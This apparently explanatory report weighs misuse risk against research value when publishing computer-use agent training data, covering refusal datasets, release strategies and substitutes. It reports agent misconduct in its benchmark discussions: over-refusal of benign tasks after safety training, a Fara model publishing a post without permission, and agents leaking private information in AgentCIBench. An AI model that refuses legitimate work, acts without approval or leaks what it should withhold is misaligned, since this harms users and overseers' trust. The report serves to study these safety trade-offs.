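Zhang and colleagues published a dataset, AgentAlign, that does this. They wrote 240 outlines of how someone might misuse a set of tools, such as searching for a person and then sending an email. A language model used each outline to generate harmful requests and harmless ones that need the same tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote refusals for the harmful requests, and another model carried out the harmless ones in a simulated environment. The dataset also includes borderline requests, such as legitimate security testing, to teach models to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones.

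Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the data and tested them on AgentHarm, which pairs 176 harmful tasks with 176 benign ones.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks refused | Average score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
| Functionary-Small | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

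The main drawback is that the models refuse more legitimate tasks. Functionary-Small refused one benign task in eight, often enough to annoy daily users. Two of the models still scored higher on benign tasks overall, because the training also made them better at using tools.

A dataset probably doesn't need many refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier research in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples and the trained chatbots responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. At that rate, GUI-360° would need about 720 refusals added to its 13,750 training trajectories. Agents could need more or fewer, but the 81 refusals in *Beyond Task Completion* suggest that collecting enough is practical.

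Mu and colleagues could have produced examples of refusal using only Word. Their pipeline could have generated requests to forge an invoice or write a threatening letter, and a model could have declined them on the first screen. Instead, every trajectory in the training set shows the agent doing what the user requested.

### Refusing and stopping in Fara

Microsoft included refusals in the training of its Fara computer-use models. For Fara-7B, Awadallah and colleagues generated harmful tasks to match screenshots from their recordings, along with variations on harmful requests from existing collections. The model refused 94.2% of the harmful requests in a chat version of AgentHarm. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another developer's agent built on the same base model, refused 3.8%. The two models' training differed in many other ways, so refusal examples may not explain the whole gap.

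At critical points, such as just before a purchase, the pipeline disabled every action except stopping. The recording agent then had to explain why it couldn't continue, and this explanation became part of the training data. The trained model stopped in time in 19 of 23 test tasks on replicas of popular websites. Three of the four failures were minor, such as marking an email as read, but in the fourth the model published a post without permission.

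Stopping every time frustrates users who have already agreed to the purchase. For the later Fara-1.5 models, Awadallah and colleagues therefore sorted tasks by whether the user had given permission, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. If something is missing, the agent should ask for it and then finish the job. An automatic check discarded any recording in which the agent took an irreversible step without approval.

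Refusals and general instruction-following together make up only 0.1% of the Fara-1.5 training examples. The three models each refused all 111 harmful tasks in the team's own benchmark. But the team had generated some of the refusal examples by rewording tasks from that benchmark, which makes the result less impressive.

### What an excluded application takes with it

A curator who leaves out email, banking and social media to prevent misuse also leaves out every recording of an agent declining a request or asking before acting in those applications, where stopping at the right time matters most. A model trained on the remaining data may still be able to use an email program, but that data has no examples of an agent using one cautiously.

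How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A model can recognise an openly harmful request, such as an instruction to send a thousand people a fake invoice, from its wording. Models trained by Zhang and colleagues learned to refuse such requests in a simulated environment and also refused them in a separate benchmark with different tools. A refusal learned in Word might therefore carry over to email reasonably well, although nobody has measured this for computer-use agents.

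Refusals of this kind are also safe to publish, because a recording in which the agent declines on the first screen doesn't show how to operate the program. It contains only a request, a screenshot and a sentence or two. A curator could leave out all recordings of successful email tasks and still release a few hundred recordings of refused ones.

Harm that appears halfway through a task is harder to handle. In the example of the forwarded document, the agent has to open the email program, find the file, notice the passwords and then stop. Ding and colleagues found that when the Claude models refused, they almost always did so at the first step. To correct this, developers would need recordings in which an agent works normally for a while and then stops, but such recordings also teach most of the task. Fara-7B's training on flights, for instance, covers everything up to the final purchase,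 and the missing step may be only a click on a clearly labelled button.

Models learn even more from recordings in which the agent asks before acting and then finishes the task. Fara-7B, trained only on the open web, completed 16.4% of the test tasks in the team's replica of an email service, while Fara-1.5-9B, which was trained in that replica, completed 77.3%. Fara-1.5-9B learned to ask before sending, but it also became much better at using email.

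A curator can't force others to keep the refusals and questions to the user in such data. Somebody building a spam agent could delete them all before training, probably with a short script. Refusal examples mainly help developers who have no bad intentions and would otherwise release an agent that does whatever its users ask. A curator who adopts context restriction to stop people who want a harmful agent may therefore make well-meaning developers' agents less careful.

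## Weighing misuse risk against research value

Leaving email data out of a release prevents some misuse, but it also removes research data and examples of careful behaviour. The omission prevents less misuse if people who want an email agent can get one another way.

### Calculating the marginal risk

A simple estimate of the marginal risk of releasing data from an application multiplies three quantities:

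marginal risk = N × Δp × H

N is the number of people likely to misuse the data, Δp is how much the data raises each person's chance of success, and H is the average harm per success.

Excluding the application doesn't reduce Δp to zero, because some skill carries over from the applications that remain. Suppose, with figures borrowed from the CUA-Universe experiment, that including an application adds 16.0 points to an agent's success rate there and that training on other applications adds 3.2. Exclusion then avoids 12.8 points. If three quarters of misusers could make equivalent data themselves, exclusion would affect only the remaining quarter, and the average reduction would be 0.25 × 12.8 = 3.2 points. (It is a coincidence that this equals the amount of skill that carries over.)

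The three-quarters figure is invented, and the experiment measured harmless tasks in benign applications, which this example uses as substitutes for harmful ones. The example therefore illustrates the method and doesn't estimate the actual risk.

The table extends the illustration to 100 misusers who each make one attempt. It shows how harmful each success would have to be for the exclusion to break even if the exclusion costs research $50,000, which is also an invented figure.

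| Misusers who can make equivalent data | Successes prevented per 100 attempts | Break-even harm per success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | $3,900 |
| Half | 6.4 | $7,800 |
| Three quarters | 3.2 | $15,600 |
| 95% | 0.64 | $78,000 |

The formula doesn't account for how easily many kinds of misuse can be repeated, or for what happens when an attempt fails. If exclusion lowers an agent's success rate from 40.2% to 27.4%, a spammer can make up the difference by running it about 47% more often. The exclusion then raises the spammer's costs slightly but doesn't reduce the spam. The lower success rate matters more when a failed attempt alerts the victim, as in many payment frauds.

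Exclusion still affects misusers who can't make their own data, but they probably have less skill and money than those who can, and may do less harm when they succeed.

If most misusers can make equivalent data, so can many universities. Exclusion then prevents less misuse, but it also does less harm to research. The harm to research probably falls by less, because a researcher who wants to check a published result needs the data behind that result, while a misuser needs only data that is good enough.

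### What a misuser could use instead

The easiest substitute for restricted training data is an agent that already works, because downloading one requires no training data. Open models have improved quickly. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested many of them under one protocol. OSWorld-Verified is a revision of the OSWorld benchmark. OSWorld 2.0 is much harder, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

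| Model | Access | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 (partial credit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 86.3 | 64.2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 84.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-CUA | Open | 84.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| CUA-Master-27B | Open | 80.2 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 54.6 | 0.8 |

On the older benchmark, the best open models are only about two points behind Claude Opus 5. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports an even higher score for its model, 86.2. In the bottom row, Qwen3.8-27B scores 26.6 points higher than Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model of the same size. Someone who switched to the newer model would gain about twice the 12.8 points that exclusion prevents in the illustration.

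Some of these models are also fairly easy to run. Yu and colleagues ran each open model below 100 billion parameters on one server with eight graphics processors, but needed six such servers for Kimi K3. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of three more models, the smallest with 9 billion parameters. It reports that the middle one, with 35 billion, scores higher than Kimi K3 on OSWorld-Verified.

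Open models still do much worse on longer and less familiar work. On OSWorld-Pro, the best open model that Zhilin Wang and colleagues tested completed 55.1% of the tasks, compared with 77.7% for the best closed model. The same open model completed 66.7% of tasks involving less common applications but only 32.9% of those on unfamiliar Linux versions or desktops. The researchers suggest that developers have little training data from such systems.

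That weakness gives limited protection against spam and automated account creation, the misuses that curators usually name. Both consist of short, repetitive tasks on popular services, where the main obstacles are the services' own defences, such as account limits and CAPTCHAs, which these benchmarks don't measure.

A misuser can also improve an agent without training it, by changing the harness, the software that connects the model to the computer. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified with Claude Opus 5 in a new harness, about ten points more than in Anthropic's own. In *OpenGCUA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) published a harness that lets models write code to control the computer. On tasks from OSWorld 2.0, it raised the average partial score of eight leading models by 19.6 points compared with clicking and typing alone. Closed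 models can still refuse harmful requests, and their providers can ban users, so changing the harness is a better substitute for training when the model is open.

AgentNet is an obvious source for anyone who does want training data. Wang and colleagues published recordings of 22,625 tasks: about 12,000 on Windows, 5,000 on macOS and 5,000 on Ubuntu. The tasks cover more than 140 applications and 190 websites. The researchers encouraged annotators to demonstrate complex tasks, including ones that use professional features or several programs. AgentNet came out a few months before GUI-360°, so people could already download thousands of Windows recordings from outside Word, Excel and PowerPoint. WildGUI, which covers 1,500 applications and websites, has since made even more available.

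Published pipelines are the third kind of substitute. Mu and colleagues promised to release theirs alongside GUI-360°, and the NorthCUA team released the code it uses to run tasks and record trajectories. The method in CUA-Master shows how little a newer pipeline depends on existing trajectories:

1. The pipeline searches YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili for tutorials on more than 650 applications.
2. A model divides each suitable video into tasks and reconstructs the clicks and typing from the narration and the changes on the screen.
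3. The model breaks the tasks into small reusable operations and combines these into new tasks, which can span several programs.
4. An agent attempts the new tasks. When it fails, the pipeline returns the computer to a point before the mistake, explains what went wrong and lets the agent continue.

On tasks that combine 40 operations across three applications, the last step raised the agent's success rate to 49.8%, from 14.6% when it had to start over after each failure.

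Dataset curators cannot withhold the tutorials that this method starts from, and there are plenty of them for popular email programs. But for the full process, Yu and colleagues collected about 115,000 training tasks and used 128 high-end graphics processors, far more than a small-time fraudster could afford. Such a person would be much more likely to download a finished model.

### What research loses

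Narrow data makes it hard to tell whether an agent has learned a general skill. OSWorld covers 13 applications on one version of Linux, while OSWorld-Pro covers 31 applications and 19 versions. The open model Minimax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro. Longer tasks explain some of the drop, but a team that tested only on OSWorld would have badly overestimated how well the model handles other work.

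Limiting training data to a few applications also makes it harder to study how well agents generalize. A researcher with only GUI-360° can train an agent on Word and Excel and test it on PowerPoint, but Microsoft makes all three programs and they share much of their layout. Success in PowerPoint would reveal little about how the agent would perform in a web browser. Excluding applications also makes it harder to find out whether exclusion works, because a curator who never records email can't calculate the transfer ratio for email.

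Safety research loses the most when login rules exclude applications such as email and banking, because an agent using them can send a private file to the wrong person or pay the wrong bill. Researchers who want to reduce such errors need recordings of agents making them.

Limiting a release may also prevent other teams from reproducing a result. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, study phone agents given written task directions that may be wrong or out of date. They train the agent to decide whether to follow all, part or none of the directions. Some of the directions come from software that explored real apps on its own. The apps in their collection include Taobao for shopping, QQ for messaging and DingTalk for work.

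Han and colleagues plan to publish their core code and the part of their benchmark that comes from two public datasets, but not the data from their own exploration. They cite privacy, licences and the apps' terms of service. They also warn that people could misuse phone agents for spam or unauthorised actions, and they list withholding the screenshots among their safeguards. Preventing misuse is therefore at most part of the reason for withholding the data, but other researchers can't use it either way.

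The private data supplies 1,789 of the 4,340 training examples, and several of the main results depend on it. Outsiders can't repeat the central test of how agents handle faulty directions, or the live test on 144 tasks, which used models trained on the private data. Another experiment trained five models on one dataset and tested them on a different one, for 30 comparisons, of which only ten use public data alone.

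Those ten support the paper's conclusion. In the published figures, the directions improved accuracy by an average of 6.4 points with the new training method and 2.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 6.8 and 3.2 points across all 30 comparisons. An outside team can therefore check the general claim, though not how well the method works in live apps.

Exploring the same apps again wouldn't recreate the private data. Han and colleagues compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% of 176 tasks still required the same steps after an update. A team that got a different result with newly collected data couldn't tell whether the method or changes in the apps caused the difference.

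### Synthetic workspaces as a partial substitute

Some of this research can use invented data. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, which tests whether agents reveal information that is inappropriate for the recipient. The benchmark uses a simulated workspace with six apps, including a messenger and a shop. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent also sends personal items from the same shopping list.

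Each of the 117 scenarios specifies what the agent must share and what it must keep private. Twelve of the fifteen agents revealed private information in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. Sharing the required information more often didn't mean leaking less. Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the required information in 96.6% of scenarios and leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 shared it in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Goel and Gurevych also tested three simple fixes, which reduced the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points in runs where the agent attempted the task.

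These safety results are useful, and obtaining them exposed nobody's real messages. But the leak rates don't predict how often agents would leak information in everyday use, because the pipeline that generated the scenarios searched for cases in which other agents completed the task and revealed something they shouldn't have. Goel and Gurevych therefore use the rates mainly to rank the agents. They released the pipeline as well as the scenarios, so other teams can create new tests as agents improve.

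In the main experiment, the agents read the contents of the apps as text. They still leaked information when they had to operate the apps themselves, which suggests that the main problem is deciding what to share rather than using the apps. A simple workspace is well suited to studying that decision. It is much less useful for studying how agents handle updates, advertisements and security checks in real apps, so it couldn't replace the data that Han and colleagues withhold.

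### Arguments for openness and for caution

Wang and colleagues argue for openness for the sake of both safety and progress. They expect agents to make consequential decisions for people, and they want researchers outside the leading companies to be able to study the agents' abilities, limits and risks. Zhou and colleagues add that the developers of the leading systems keep the weights, full prompts, control software and trajectories private. Other researchers therefore can't reproduce the systems' behaviour or work out which design choices matter. As part of OpenGCUA, Zhou and colleagues released trajectories from all eight models they tested.

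These are good reasons to publish a broad range of trajectories, but they don't show that every application belongs in a public dataset. Neither project is completely open. Wang and colleagues trained two of their models on 41,428 trajectories, nearly twice as many as they published, and the first OpenGCUA release doesn't include a trained model.

The case for caution starts from the fact that a public release gives every user the same data. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which an AI system advises an attacker and a defender without knowing which of them receives the advice. It analyses the trade-off between helping the defender and not helping the attacker. Releasing a dataset publicly poses much the same problem, since spammers and the people who build spam filters download the same files.

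Researchers and companies have already looked for options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Coordinated disclosure usually gives a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before the flaw is made public. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version and publishing the full model nine months later. Irene Solaiman later described release options ranging from fully closed to fully open, and Toby Shevlane proposed structured access, in which people use a system through a controlled service without receiving its files.

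*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) presents a mathematical game about cybersecurity in which an AI company decides when to give a new model to a defender and an attacker. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Because the defender's process is longer, giving both sides a better model at the same time doesn't remove the attacker's advantage.

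In the game, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and barely changed the defender's overall result. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender first worked better than releasing it to everyone at once. The best head start, 24 weeks, lowered the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

Landolt and colleagues estimated the models' abilities by asking a panel of AI personas to interpret benchmark results, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Giving defenders earlier access was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied these estimates. However, the claim that equal access gives defenders no advantage may not hold for every system. Heldt and colleagues found that agents scored higher at repair than at attack in two of their five nonpublic software environments and lower in the other three.

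In this game's terms, context restriction is an embargo, because nobody receives the excluded data, so defenders get no head start. A curator who followed the game's logic would instead share sensitive trajectories with defenders first, such as an email provider that wants to train a system to detect automated spam.

Early access to trajectories may help defenders less than early access to details of a software flaw, because a patch can close the flaw but no patch stops agents from filling in forms. The defenders' head start also depends on attackers having nothing equivalent in the meantime, and for popular applications, open models and tutorial videos have already removed most of that advantage.

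### When exclusion is worth its cost

Excluding a common desktop email program from the training data is hard to justify. Many people might misuse an email agent, but they already have good substitutes for one, and an agent trained on other applications would still gain some skill at email. Researchers would also lose data from one of the applications where safety work matters most. Adding examples of agents refusing harmful requests would probably do more good than leaving the program out.

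An internal payment system at a bank is a much better candidate for exclusion. It has no public tutorials, few people outside the bank can practise on it, and failed attempts at fraud would probably alert the bank. Few researchers would need recordings of it, and those who did could sign an agreement. With the same invented research cost of $50,000, five potential misusers and no substitutes, exclusion would break even at about $78,000 per successful fraud, which a single fraudulent corporate payment can exceed.

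A curator can sometimes exclude one task and keep the rest of an application's data. For example, recordings of an agent bypassing a social network's checks against bulk registration would be useful to spammers and hard for them to replace. If the curator left out only those recordings, researchers could still study how agents read posts, adjust privacy settings or ask before publishing. Exploits for unpatched flaws are scarce and potentially very harmful, so they also meet the conditions for exclusion, but only until a fix reaches users.

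The case for withholding data can weaken quickly as substitutes improve. A curator who withheld browser recordings when small open models completed about half of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified would have less reason to withhold them now that such models complete four fifths. A curator who makes the recordings but keeps them private can release them later without having to start collecting from scratch.
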